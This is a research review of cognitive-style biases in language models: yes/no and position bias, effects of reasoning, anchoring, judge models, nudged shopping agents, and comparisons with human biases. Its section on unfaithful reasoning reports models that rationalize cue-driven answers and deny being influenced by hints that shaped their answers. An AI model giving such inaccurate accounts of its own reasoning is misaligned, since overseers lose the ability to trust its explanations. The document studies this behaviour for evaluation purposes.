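A small measured bias can mean that a model is robust or that the questions were easy for it. GPT-5.4-mini, without reasoning, had a word part near zero even though it was close to a tie on 17 of the 18 dilemmas in the main analysis, where an attachment to the word "yes" or "no" would have been easy to detect. Its fitted susceptibility was −0.03, with a plausible range from −0.12 to +0.09. This is good evidence that its word bias is small, but it doesn't show that the model is robust in general, since its verdict attachment with letters was +0.22.

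Gemini 3 Flash was close to a tie on only three dilemmas. On the rest, its opinion was too strong for the wording to matter. The fit suggests that it had sizeable preferences for the word "no" and for the first printed answer, which partly cancelled each other. Three dilemmas are too few to be confident either that it has these preferences or that it is unbiased.

The same question arises for *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, which measured the total the same way, by asking both whether an action was wrong and whether it was acceptable. The largest bias on its moral questions was 6.6 points, compared with 91 for Sonnet 4.5. The models and wording differed, and the large totals in Huang's results were mostly from Claude models. But according to the paper, balancing the questions only partly cancels the bias when a model's answers to one of them are already at 0% or 100%.

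Framing can shift the probabilities a model reports without changing its choices. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that assigns probabilities to options, on a choice between a certain outcome and a risky one. In an edited version of the task, Jev chose the certain outcome in all 1,000 trials, whether the prompt described gains or losses. But it gave the risky option a probability 10.7 points lower on average when the prompt described losses. Jev already gave the certain outcome a much higher probability, so this shift did not change its choice.

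## Justification: what asking for reasons changes

Asking a model to explain its answer can change the answer in two ways. If the model writes its reasons first, they can influence the answer. Reasons written afterwards come too late to do so, but the request can still shift the answer because it adds words to the prompt.

### Why it matters which comes first

A model computes each token's probability from the prompt and the tokens it has already written. Call the prompt *x*, the reasons *r* and the answer *y*. If the reasons come first, the probability of the whole reply is

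*P*(*r*, *y* | *x*) = *P*(*r* | *x*) × *P*(*y* | *x*, *r*)

where the bar means "given". If the answer comes first, it is

*P*(*y*, *r* | *x*) = *P*(*y* | *x*) × *P*(*r* | *x*, *y*)

In the second formula, the model answers before it writes the reasons, so the answer's probability doesn't depend on *r*. The answer then influences the reasons, so a model that picked B because of its label will probably write an argument for B.

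A researcher can measure the effect of the request alone by comparing a prompt that asks for only an answer with one that asks for an answer followed by an explanation. Brucks and Toubia did not specify which should come first, so GPT-4 may have answered first, in which case the request alone caused the drop in its biases. Thinking models complicate the comparison because they reason before the visible answer with either prompt, and an explanation after the answer may repeat some of that reasoning.

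Reasons written before an answer don't necessarily determine it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a kind of error in which a model calculates a triangle's longest side as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 in the next step without mentioning the change. Part of the calculation evidently happened outside the written steps.

The reasons can also be biased. Suppose a model picks the first of two equally good options 70% of the time when it answers directly. When it reasons before answering, its reasons favour the first option 60% of the time, and it follows its reasons 95% of the time. It then picks the first option in 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 59% of cases, so reasoning reduces the bias. But if its reasons favour the first option 80% of the time, it picks that option in 77% of cases, and reasoning increases the bias. Something like this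 probably happened with the research designs in the section on order, where a model criticized a flaw when the designs were presented in one order and praised it when they were presented in the other.

### What giving reasons does to people

Research on people suggests that asking for reasons could both help and harm. GPT-4's smaller biases fit the first section's finding about accountable people, which Brucks and Toubia take from a 1999 review by Lerner and Tetlock. But GPT-3's order bias grew when it had to give reasons.

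The evidence of harm comes from the 1993 poster experiment by Wilson and colleagues, *Introspecting about Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*. The experiment also showed that people can be less happy with a choice after explaining it.

Brucks and Toubia suggest that a model asked to justify a hiring decision might favour the candidate with the higher grade average because grades are easy to cite, just as people who gave reasons favoured humorous posters. Their experiment couldn't detect this because each set appeared equally often in each position and under each label, so a preference for sets that are easy to describe would cancel out of both bias measures. A request for reasons could therefore reduce order and label bias while making the choices worse. Testing this would require options that differ in how easy their merits are to describe, and an independent measure of which option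 is better.

### The same model with and without reasoning

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, ran several models on the moral dilemmas from the previous section, varying how much they reasoned before answering. The table compares each model's results without reasoning and at the highest reasoning setting tested. As before, the total is the sum of the word and position parts, apart from rounding, and a total of −1 means the model always answered "no".

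| Model | Total | Word part | Position part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 → −0.22 | −0.70 → −0.15 | −0.21 → −0.07 |
| Opus 5 | −0.32 → −0.04 | −0.23 → −0.06 | −0.09 → +0.02 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | −0.27 → −0.18 | −0.15 → −0.16 | −0.13 → −0.02 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | +0.01 → +0.11 | +0.01 → +0.10 | +0.01 → +0.01 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | −0.08 → −0.09 | −0.03 → −0.02 | −0.05 → −0.08 |

Reasoning greatly reduced the largest biases, but the effect varied between models and between parts of the bias. In Sonnet 4.6, it nearly eliminated the preference for the last printed answer but left the preference for the word "no" intact. Sonnet 4.5's word preference fell by more than three-quarters, so reasoning can reduce a word preference even though the model still has to write "yes" or "no" at the end.

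GPT-5.4-mini had almost no yes/no bias without reasoning, but a bias towards "yes" of 0.19 at low effort and 0.11 at high effort. Luna's bias towards the affirmative verdict fell from 0.42 to 0.32 and then 0.22, but its total hardly changed, so the total alone doesn't show the improvement.

The setting a researcher requests is also a poor guide to how much a model reasons. At low effort, Sonnet 4.6 wrote no reasoning on 96.5% of calls, Sonnet 5 on 99.1% and Luna on 60.5%. Comparing Sonnet 5 at "off" and "low" therefore almost entirely compares answers written without reasoning. Sonnet 4.6 used a median of seven reasoning tokens with a budget of about 8,000, and a median of 656 at its maximum setting.

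### Longer reasoning and anchoring

In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) tested whether more reasoning reduces six biases known from psychology, including anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards itself. Seven models answered 30 questions about management decisions, with and without a feature meant to trigger a bias. Kraishan divided the change in the average answer by the length of the answer scale, so a move from 4.0 to 5.6 on a scale from 0 to 10 scores 0.16.

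That is about the average size of the anchoring effect, which appeared in all seven models. Thinking didn't reliably reduce it or any of the other biases. Across all six biases, the thinking models were slightly more biased than their non-thinking counterparts, by 0.031, but the plausible range ran from −0.010 to +0.074. The biases also didn't reliably shrink as a model used more reasoning tokens.

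Kraishan's results are stronger evidence against a large benefit from more reasoning than against a small one. Only five of the questions tested anchoring, and the amount of reasoning varied less than Kraishan intended. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens whether its limit was 1,024 or 8,192, and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged only 620 at the highest limit. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded the lowest limit, and their thinking couldn't be turned off.

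An added instruction to restate every number in the prompt before answering may have reduced anchoring slightly. Anchoring fell on all five questions, by an average of 0.015, about a tenth of the effect, but with so few questions the drop could be due to chance (*p* = 0.057).

Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, are more optimistic about reasoning. Some of their 100 questions first asked for a comparison, such as whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and then for an estimate. Others put an unrelated number before the question, such as a slot machine stopping on 114 before a question about a pelican's weight. For the comparison questions, they used a high and a low anchor and calculated

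A = |(median answer with high anchor − median answer with low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)|

With anchors of 1,000 and 3,000, median answers of 1,500 and 2,500 would give A = 0.5. A question counted as anchored if A exceeded 0.4 and the difference was statistically significant. For the unrelated numbers, the criterion was a statistically significant change averaging more than 20% of the original answer.

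The two thinking models anchored least often, with Qwen3-235B anchoring on 22% of questions and DeepSeek-R1 on 25%. GPT-4o anchored on 27%, and the other eight models on 35% to 61%. But most of those eight were much smaller, so the ranking can't show that thinking reduced anchoring. Kraishan's comparison is fairer because it matched models within families and, for two of them, switched thinking on and off in the same model or compared closely related versions.

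Huang and colleagues also tried to reduce anchoring in two small models. Asking the models to think carefully raised the anchoring rate slightly, from 34.7% to 36.8% for Llama 3.1 and from 40.0% to 43.0% for Qwen 2.5. A two-step procedure, in which the model first set a standard for judging the question and then answered, reduced Llama's rate to 24.7% but left Qwen's at 40.8%. Qwen improved on the comparison questions and got worse on those with unrelated numbers.

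Reasoning may be less able to remove the effect of an anchor than a preference for a position or word. A model has no obvious argument for choosing an option because it comes last, but it can easily treat a number in the prompt as evidence. DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the anchor in its reasoning more often on questions where the anchor had affected its answer. This fits the explanation but doesn't show that mentioning the anchor caused the effect.

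### Reasons from models that act as judges

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) shows why it is important to check when a judge writes its reasons. In the experiment, five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters compared summaries. In most tests, the same language model had written both summaries as paraphrases. The researchers labelled one as the work of a language model and the other as the work of an older extraction program, so the labels gave the judges no useful information.

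The basic prompt asked for a verdict and a short explanation. A structured prompt also told the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. In a third procedure, the judge first wrote notes on these criteria with supporting quotations. It then scored the summaries using only these notes, which it could no longer change.

The table shows the share of the overall change in verdicts that went in the direction a cue favoured. A value of 1 means all of the change did.

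| Cue | Basic prompt | Structured prompt | Notes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source labels | 1.00 | 0.91–1.00 | 0.00–0.77 |
| Source labels swapped | About 0 | Low in some models, near 1.00 in Qwen 2.5 | Mostly near 0 |
| One summary padded with repetition | 0.35–0.70 | 0.90–0.97 | 0.00–0.18 |
| One summary reworded to sound confident | 0.35–0.65 | 0.90–0.96 | 0.00–0.15 |

The structured prompt clearly made the judges more susceptible to padding and a confident tone. The evidence that it made them more susceptible to source labels is weaker, because with the labels in their original places, measured susceptibility was already at its maximum under the basic prompt and couldn't rise. It rose in some models when the labels were swapped.

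The basic prompt's results are also strange for a label effect. A judge that favours a particular source label should switch its choice when that label moves to the other summary, but these judges didn't. The presence of labels alone could have produced these results by pushing the judges towards the same summary both times.

These values show the direction of the changes but not their size. Padding moved 9 to 14 percentage points of the verdicts towards the padded summary under the structured prompt, 4 to 11 under the basic prompt, and at most 2 when the notes came first.

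Tapwal and colleagues say the structured prompt makes the judge reason before its verdict, but their output format puts the verdict before the explanation. If the judges followed that format, the criteria could influence the verdict only as part of the prompt, and the explanation couldn't influence it at all. The experiment would then show harm from the request itself, not from reasoning before the verdict.

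The procedure that did put reasons first worked best, but it also added quotations and separate scoring, so the order may not be the only reason. When no labels were shown, it also led judges to call 82% to 94% of the paraphrased pairs ties, which is the sensible verdict. The basic prompt produced almost no ties and the structured one produced 71% to 84%, so the structured prompt helped judges recognize equally good summaries, even though it also made them more vulnerable to style.

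### When the reasons leave out the cause

An explanation is faithful if it identifies what led to the answer. When a model chooses an option because of its position but cites only the option's merits, its explanation is a rationalization, even if it sounds convincing and everything in it is true.

Turpin, Michael, Perez and Bowman tested for this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 worked examples in which the correct option was always in the same place, such as A. According to Barez and colleagues, the models often picked that option on a new question too, but never mentioned the pattern in their step-by-step reasoning. When the option was wrong, the models still wrote detailed arguments for it. Across the tests, biased prompts reduced accuracy by as much as 36%.

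The models in these tests reasoned before answering, which could have corrected the bias, but they often argued for the option that the pattern favoured. A reader could not tell from the reasoning alone that position mattered, but could find out by reordering the options and asking again.

Later experiments on thinking models usually put a hint in the prompt and check whether the reasoning acknowledges it. In a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues (summarized by Barez and colleagues), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites cases where thinking models wrote that they saw no hints in the question, even though hints had affected their answers.

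Thinking models may still disclose such influences more than other models do. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study in which QwQ-32B, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 were substantially more faithful than their non-thinking counterparts. But that study tested only one kind of hint, which relied on the model's tendency to agree with the user.

Rationalization also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) found it on ordinary questions and tentatively attributed it to models' preferences for answering "yes" or "no". The rate reached 13% in one production model, but was 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on. These low rates don't contradict the hint experiments, which measure how often a model discloses an influence that researchers deliberately introduced. On most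 ordinary questions, a yes/no preference may have little chance to change the answer.

Whether a model must mention a hint to be faithful is disputed. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It also points out that a mention doesn't prove the model relied on the hint, since the model might bring it up only while checking its answer. These are good reasons not to treat the 25% and 39% figures as exact measures of honesty. But the reasoning is still not a reliable way to detect a position effect, because position can influence an answer even when the reasoning doesn't mention it.

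Some biased answers are easier to spot because the reasoning doesn't support them. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2025) describes models that reason correctly towards the right answer, then abruptly give the biased one. The bias seems to act at the final step in these cases, whereas in a rationalization it has already shaped the argument. A reader can notice the mismatch even if the explanation doesn't include its cause.

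An early guess can also interfere with sound reasoning. In *The First Impression Problem* (2025), models that had followed a correct procedure could still be swayed by their initial guess when they checked their work. This led them to reason for longer than they needed to, so a long chain of reasoning doesn't necessarily mean a more careful judgment.

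## Whether models are biased in the way people are

Order, labels, framing and requests for reasons affect both people and models, but a model's bias can resemble a human one in some respects and not in others. Comparing them raises four separate questions: whether the same features of a question affect both, whether those features shift answers in the same direction, whether the shifts are equally large, and whether they have the same cause.

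The most useful evidence comes from experiments that give people and models the same material, though identical wording doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* gave ChatGPT and Sonnet moral dilemmas with the same wording, options and rating scale that people had seen. If a model is more likely than people to choose the first option or the letter A, its answers will differ from theirs even where its moral views don't. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)", and concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgments couldn't be upheld. A safer comparison is how much each group's answers change when the presentation changes.

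### Which features matter

Survey researchers know many changes of wording that shift people's answers, and some that don't. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, tested both kinds on nine models, seven of them based on Llama 2, using 2,578 pairs of opinion questions. Five of the changes affect people's answers: inviting agreement ("Wouldn't you agree that..."), replacing "not allowed" with "forbidden", reversing the options, adding "don't know", and removing the middle option. The other three were kinds of misspelling, which don't.

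No model shifted in the human direction on all five changes, and misspellings shifted every model's answers. Llama 2 models trained on human feedback for conversation tended to be less sensitive than the versions without that training to the changes that affect people, and more sensitive to misspellings. These models are old, but most of the newer ones that Schwager and colleagues tested were also more sensitive to incidental changes than to rewording of the question.

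The yes/no bias also appears to be larger in models than in people. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared models with three samples of people (285, 474 and 491 participants). For the third sample, they adapted everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum and asked about both a behaviour and its opposite. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, the difference between "yes" and "no" averaged 4.6 percentage points in people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points in the four models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1).

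Models can also lack a bias that people have. People often continue a failing project because they have already spent money on it, which psychologists call the sunk cost effect. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) tested gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, for this effect. Mentioning the earlier spending never changed the share of decisions to continue by more than two percentage points, compared with about 35 in the human studies. The test was easy, though, because the prompt stated that the project had poor prospects and that abandoning it would cost less.

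Some features may matter to models but hardly at all to people. In *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) studied more than six million product listings on Etsy. They had GPT-5-mini make a decision about each listing, then measured how much the listing's text helped another model predict that decision. Listings written after ChatGPT's release contained 0.143 bits more information about these decisions, over 40% of the largest possible increase. A human study of the same listings found little or no such change. The model's decisions became easier to predict from the text, but this could mean more rejections as well as more selections.

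### Direction

Models often share people's clear tendencies. One example is omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by doing nothing. Cheung and colleagues found that the models they tested endorsed inaction more strongly than people did.

On questions about helping others, such as whether to stay in a job you hate that helps many people, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. 404 Media reports that the models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before. A comparison that used only questions where the altruistic option required action would have shown almost no difference between models and people.

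*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested omission bias on more scenarios, without a human comparison. In one version of a scenario, a friend will put down a badly injured deer only if you ask. In the other, the friend will do it unless you object. A model that answers "no" both times lets the deer suffer in the first version and die in the second, so its answers are inconsistent about what should happen to the deer. Gemma 3 12B recommended inaction in both versions of 55.0% of the 218 scenarios, compared with 29.8% for the larger Gemma 3 27B and 11.0% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Gemini 2.0 Flash leaned toward action, which it recommended in both versions of 22.7% of scenarios, compared with 6.3% for inaction.

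These rates would be lower for an ordinary set of dilemmas. Lee and colleagues kept only scenarios on which simulated philosophers disagreed, which raised the average across models from about 17% for a random selection to about 30%. Inaction also always corresponded to the answer "no", so a model biased towards that word would appear to prefer inaction. Huang's method of separating the word from the verdict could distinguish between these two biases. It also showed that the direction of the word bias varies between models, since Sonnet 5, unlike the older Sonnet 4.5, leaned towards "yes".

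The direction of order effects varies even more. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 17 models and 30 people choose between the same 50 pairs of products. The models acted as agents, operating the shop's web pages themselves. The experiment varied which product came first and whether one carried a nudge, a short message such as "This product is a best seller!". The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to a product's chance of being chosen.

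| Chooser | Seen first | Higher rating | Lower price | Nudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | +4.0 | +5.0 | +9.4 | +9.9 |
| GPT-5 | +16.7 | +61.8 | +24.5 | +13.4 |
| o3 | +13.4 | +77.6 | +15.2 | +7.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9.2 | +46.7 | +32.5 | +37.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −35.4 | +7.8 | +9.0 | +0.7 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | +88.8 | +2.9 | −0.9 | +0.5 |

Nine of the 17 models leaned towards the first product and eight towards the second, though only four of these effects were statistically significant. When the two products had the same rating, the order effect was significant in 13 models, most of which favoured the second product. People don't have a single order bias either, as the ballots and telephone surveys in the first section showed. But none of the human results resemble those of GPT-4.1 Nano, which bought the first product almost regardless of what it was.

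### Size

Cherep and colleagues conclude from the shopping experiment that models are more susceptible than people on every feature they measured. This is clearly true of ratings for most models, but not of nudges, which affected nine of the 17 models less than they affected people (9.9 points). The human figures are also imprecise, and only the one for nudges was statistically significant. Their overall score, an average of the four features, is about 7 points for people and 13 to 31 for the models, but it counts a preference for well-reviewed products in the same way as a preference for whichever product came first.

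An earlier experiment found a more consistent difference. Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025), in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, gave eight models a game that people had already played. The player chooses one of several baskets, each containing between zero and ten of each prize. The prizes have different point values, which always add up to 30. If one prize is worth 20 points and another 10, a basket with four of the first and seven of the second is worth 4 × 20 + 7 × 10 = 150 points. The numbers in the baskets are hidden, and in these games the player loses two points for each number revealed.

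In some rounds, the game offered one basket as a default, which the player could accept or decline. In others, it suggested a basket, either at the start or after the player had chosen.

| Choice | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the default basket when the game didn't offer it as a default | 51% | Similar for most, 33% for GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| Chose it when the game did | 88% | 89% to 100% |
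| Took an early suggestion | 37% | 62% to 99% |
| Took a late suggestion | 34% | Higher for most, but 13% for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 15% for o3-mini |

The early suggestions are the best evidence that models are easier to influence than people, because every model took them much more often than people did. For defaults, the difference is at most 12 percentage points, because people chose the default basket most of the time. The same model can also be more suggestible than people when a suggestion comes early and less suggestible when it comes late. Gemini 1.5 Flash took 62% of early suggestions and only 13% of late ones.

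Newer models still respond strongly to such nudges. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) rebuilt an online grocery store from a human experiment and had 3,600 agents shop there, running on six models including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each agent bought six products, each chosen from a pair. If the nudges had no effect, agents would have chosen the nudged product 50% of the time. With reasoning turned off, they chose it about 92% of the time when the store had preselected it and 96% when the store displayed it as having the highest customer satisfaction.

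Halimeh and colleagues report that the agents were more responsive than the people in the original experiment. That comparison is looser than one within a single study, because the original shoppers used a German version of the store. The agents' choices were close to the maximum, so we can't tell from these figures which of the stronger models was more susceptible.

### Causes

Explanations of human bias often rely on the limits of human minds. For example, someone may accept a default to save the effort of comparing alternatives. A model may have learned similar behaviour from human writing, but it doesn't get tired or bored, so we can't assume the same explanation applies.

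Training gives models a possible source of bias that people don't have. In their fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the version tuned as a chatbot had strong omission and yes/no biases. Neither the version without this tuning nor Centaur, a version tuned on data from psychology experiments, had either bias. This is good evidence that chatbot training caused these biases in Llama. But such training may not generally make models more biased. In Tjuatja and colleagues' survey test, it made models respond less to the wording changes that shift people's answers.

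Similar choices can also come from different processes. In the basket game, Gemini 1.5 Pro ended up with the default basket about as often as people did, but it nearly always declined the default when offered it and then often chose the same basket anyway. GPT-4o mini spent many points revealing whole rows or columns, while GPT-3.5 Turbo usually chose without revealing anything.

Bose found that models may show framing bias because they recognize the experiment, a cause specific to models. The test used the classic disease problem and a new version about a logistics failure. When the prompt presented the disease problem as a routine task, gpt-oss-120B nearly always chose the safe option, and the gain and loss versions differed by two percentage points. When the prompt described it as a framing experiment, the difference rose to 62 points, compared with about 50 in people.

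The same model behaved similarly in a conformity test where several other participants gave the same obviously wrong answer about the lengths of lines. People go along with the group about 37% of the time. The model never did so unless the prompt named the experiment, in which case it went along 83.3% of the time. In some replies, it gave the correct answer and then said that it was following the group instead.

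Two Llama models hardly changed when the prompt named the conformity experiment, so this explanation doesn't apply to every model. It also can't account for the framing effects in studies that never mentioned framing. But it shows how a researcher could get a result similar to the human one, even in approximate size, from a model that was imitating an experiment described in its training data.

### When following a cue is reasonable

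Some of these effects may not be biases. People who write a question usually choose the order, the default and the wording for a reason, and the person answering can learn something from those choices. The psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie call this information leakage. Speakers are more likely to call a glass "half empty" if it used to be full, so a listener can infer something about the glass's past from the description, even though "half full" is logically equivalent.

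The same could be true of order. Suppose that two job applicants look equally good, and that people who write such prompts put the better applicant first 60% of the time. Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief, gives the odds that the first applicant is better:

odds = (odds from content) × *P*(this order | first is better) / *P*(this order | second is better)

Here the odds are 1 × 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, or a probability of 60%. A chooser with no other information should pick the first applicant.

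One of Lee and colleagues' examples has this problem. They describe a model that would let surgery go ahead if it is already scheduled but wouldn't arrange it otherwise, and they regard the two cases as medically identical. But surgery is usually scheduled because a doctor recommended it, so a sensible adviser could give different answers without favouring inaction.

Defaults can be informative too. In the basket game, the default was always the basket with the most prizes in total, so accepting it was a good strategy. GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3 Haiku accepted it every time and earned 179.5 points on average. People accepted it less often and earned 174.9, while perfect play would have earned 183.6. The difference between these models and people could be chance, but the models clearly didn't score worse for being "hypersensitive".

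The game picked the basket for early suggestions at random, so the choice contained no information, although the suggestion did reveal one number in that basket for free. Without suggestions, people and GPT-4o both earned about 171 points. With early suggestions, people earned 172, while GPT-4o earned less than 159. The models followed the cue whether or not it helped, and people were better at telling the difference.

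The grocery experiment fits the idea of reasonable inference better. High customer satisfaction is some evidence that a product is good, while preselection is much weaker evidence. When Halimeh and colleagues had agents reason more, the agents chose the preselected product less often (86% instead of 92%) and the product with the highest satisfaction slightly more often (98% instead of 96%). They explain this by analogy with fast and slow thinking in people, but getting better at weighing evidence would produce the same changes.

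The shopping experiment gives mixed evidence. When the prompt added that the user didn't trust experts, the effect of expert recommendations nearly disappeared, as it should if the models had been using them as advice. But larger differences in price or rating had little more effect than small ones. Someone who used these differences as evidence should give more weight to a doubled price than to a slightly higher one.

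### Anchors on known and invented quantities

Bose's anchoring experiment shows how hard it can be to distinguish bias from inference. The model estimated quantities after seeing a number. An index measures the number's effect, where 0 means no effect and 1 means the model essentially repeated the number. The median was exactly 0 for general-knowledge questions and between 0.90 and 1.01 for invented quantities, such as facts about commodities that don't exist. The figure for people is about 0.49.

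A perfectly rational estimator could produce both results. Suppose it already has an estimate *k* with uncertainty *σ*ₖ, and it expects the anchor *a* to miss the true value by about *σ*ₐ. If both kinds of error follow a bell curve and are independent, its best estimate is

(1 − *w*)*k* + *wa*, where *w* = *σ*ₖ² / (*σ*ₖ² + *σ*ₐ²)

If the answer is known, *σ*ₖ is 0, so *w* is 0 and the anchor has no effect. If almost nothing is known about it, *σ*ₖ is very large and *w* is close to 1. When the two uncertainties are equal, *w* is 0.5, close to the human figure.

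Bose gives this interpretation and a mechanical bias equal weight. The interpretation also makes the comparison with people less clear, because people are often unsure about general-knowledge questions that a large model can answer exactly. A question that tests partial knowledge in people can therefore test complete knowledge in the model. Bose suggests that the model lacks people's partial reliance on an anchor, but the experiment included no quantities that the model knew only roughly. Kraishan's management questions, which had no known answers, did produce partial anchoring in seven other models.

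### When the presentation is random

It is reasonable to draw inferences from the presentation only if it contains information. If a coin decides which applicant comes first, either order is equally likely regardless of who is better. The fraction in Bayes' rule becomes 0.5 / 0.5 = 1, so the order should change nothing. Similarly, a random anchor can be arbitrarily far from the truth. As *σ*ₐ grows, *w* falls towards 0, so even someone who knows only a little should ignore the anchor.

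Researchers usually randomize or balance the order of the options, but the prompt doesn't mention this. Favouring the first option might therefore be reasonable given how people normally write prompts, but it still distorts the result.

Inferring something from the presentation is harder to justify when the chooser can tell that it is random. Californian voters who know that chance decides their ballot order can't reasonably treat first place as a recommendation. The slot-machine number in Huang, Bie and colleagues' anchoring test was also plainly irrelevant. To test this directly, a researcher could tell a model that a coin flip decided the order. If inference fully explained the order effect, the effect should then disappear, although people often fail to disregard information they know is worthless.

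Inference also explains some effects much better than others. A model seems unlikely to learn more about a set of countries from the letter B than from the letter C, or to learn anything about someone's opinion of the army from a misspelling. And if the order of products indicated which was better, models trained on similar text should mostly lean the same way, but GPT-4.1 Nano and Claude 3.5 Haiku leaned strongly in opposite directions.

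### Borrowing methods from psychology

Researchers can use psychology's methods on models without settling what causes the effects they find. Swapping two options and counting the changed answers measures an order effect whether it comes from limited attention, chatbot training or a reasonable guess. Maximilian Maier, who co-wrote the moral-dilemma study, told Dolan that such tests are necessary because developers often train models on people's ratings of their replies. Someone who rates a single reply can't see that the model would have given the opposite advice if the question had been worded differently.

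Some methods for studying bias in people need changing before they can be used on models. In experiments on the false consensus effect, people state a preference and estimate how many others share it, and they tend to guess too high. Bose tried this with repeated calls to one model, which seemed to guess too low by 3.8 to 18.5 points. But repeated calls to one model are not equivalent to a sample of different people. The calls mostly agreed with one another, so the true share with the same preference was far higher than in any human group.

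Research on human biases is useful for choosing which features of a prompt to test, but it doesn't reliably predict the results. The size of an effect in people doesn't tell us its size in a model, and a remedy that works by making people less tired or more attentive may do nothing for a model. A model that reproduces a well-known human bias isn't necessarily a good substitute for human participants, since it may respond quite differently from people to another change in the question.

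## Why telling a model to ignore a feature works poorly

As the previous section suggested, telling the model that the order is random tests whether an order effect comes from an inference about the writer. Brucks and Toubia did this in their second study, using the same version of GPT-4 and the conditions that had produced the most bias: letters as labels, the question of which item is closer, and no request for reasons. Each set now held a single word, which made the comparison easier.

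A third of the prompts contained only the question. Another third ended with "I have randomized the order and labels of these two items." The rest ended with the same sentence, but with "chosen" instead of "randomized". Every triplet of words appeared in all four layouts under all three conditions, and GPT-4 gave 64,311 usable answers.

The design distinguishes between two hypotheses. If GPT-4 treats an item's position as information about the item, "randomized" should weaken the bias and "chosen" might strengthen it. If it just favors certain positions and letters regardless of why the writer used them, neither sentence should affect the bias.

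| Sentence added | First option chosen | B chosen over C |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 64.1% | 67.30% |
| "Randomized" | 63.82% | 65.95% |
| "Chosen" | 65.00% | about 66.9% |

(The approximate figures are worked out from the study's overall averages.)

The first-option column has the pattern the first hypothesis predicts, but the differences are tiny. If the bias had come entirely from an inference about the writer, "randomized" should have cut the first option's share by 14 points, to 50%, but the share fell by only about 0.2 points. The preference for B fell by 1.35 points out of 17, and "chosen" lowered it slightly too, which the first hypothesis doesn't predict.

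The effect on Llama 3.1 was larger and fits neither hypothesis. With either sentence in the prompt, the model favoured the second item, and its order bias grew. The two sentences have opposite meanings, so their shared effect probably comes from something they have in common, such as mentioning order and labels.

These results don't show where the bias came from. GPT-4 could have learned it from writers' habits during training, and it could then affect answers regardless of any information in the prompt about the order. But the results are good evidence that GPT-4's preference was not a conclusion it would revise given better information.

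### Why a similar statement helped with prices

The idea for the experiment came from Gui and Toubia's *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (2023). They had GPT-4o-mini play a shopper deciding whether to buy each of 40 grocery products, at prices from zero to twice the regular price, and asked about a thousand people the same questions. People bought less as the price rose, but the simulated shoppers bought most at moderate prices and less at low ones.

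Gui and Toubia found a likely reason when they asked the model to fill in details that the prompt had left out. When the product's price was higher, the model also supplied higher prices for the shopper's last purchase and the competing product, and a longer time until the product expired. These are sensible guesses about real shops, but they mean that an experiment designed to change only the price was changing several things.

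Gui and Toubia call such a prompt ambiguous, because it fits two questions with different correct answers. One is what customers do when the price happens to be $5, and the other is what they would do if someone set it to $5 and left everything else alone. Researchers who study cause and effect write these as

*P*(buy | price) and *P*(buy | do(price))

In the first, the price can carry information about the shop and the shopper. In the second it can't.

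Gui and Toubia then told the models that the price was drawn at random from a stated range. The error in the simulated purchase rates, measured against human rates, fell in every model they tested, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1, by between 1% and more than 60%. For GPT-4o-mini, the average error fell from 53 percentage points to 40, which is still far too large for a usable forecast.

The statement about randomness may not account for all of the improvement. The new prompt also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert predicting what a customer would do.

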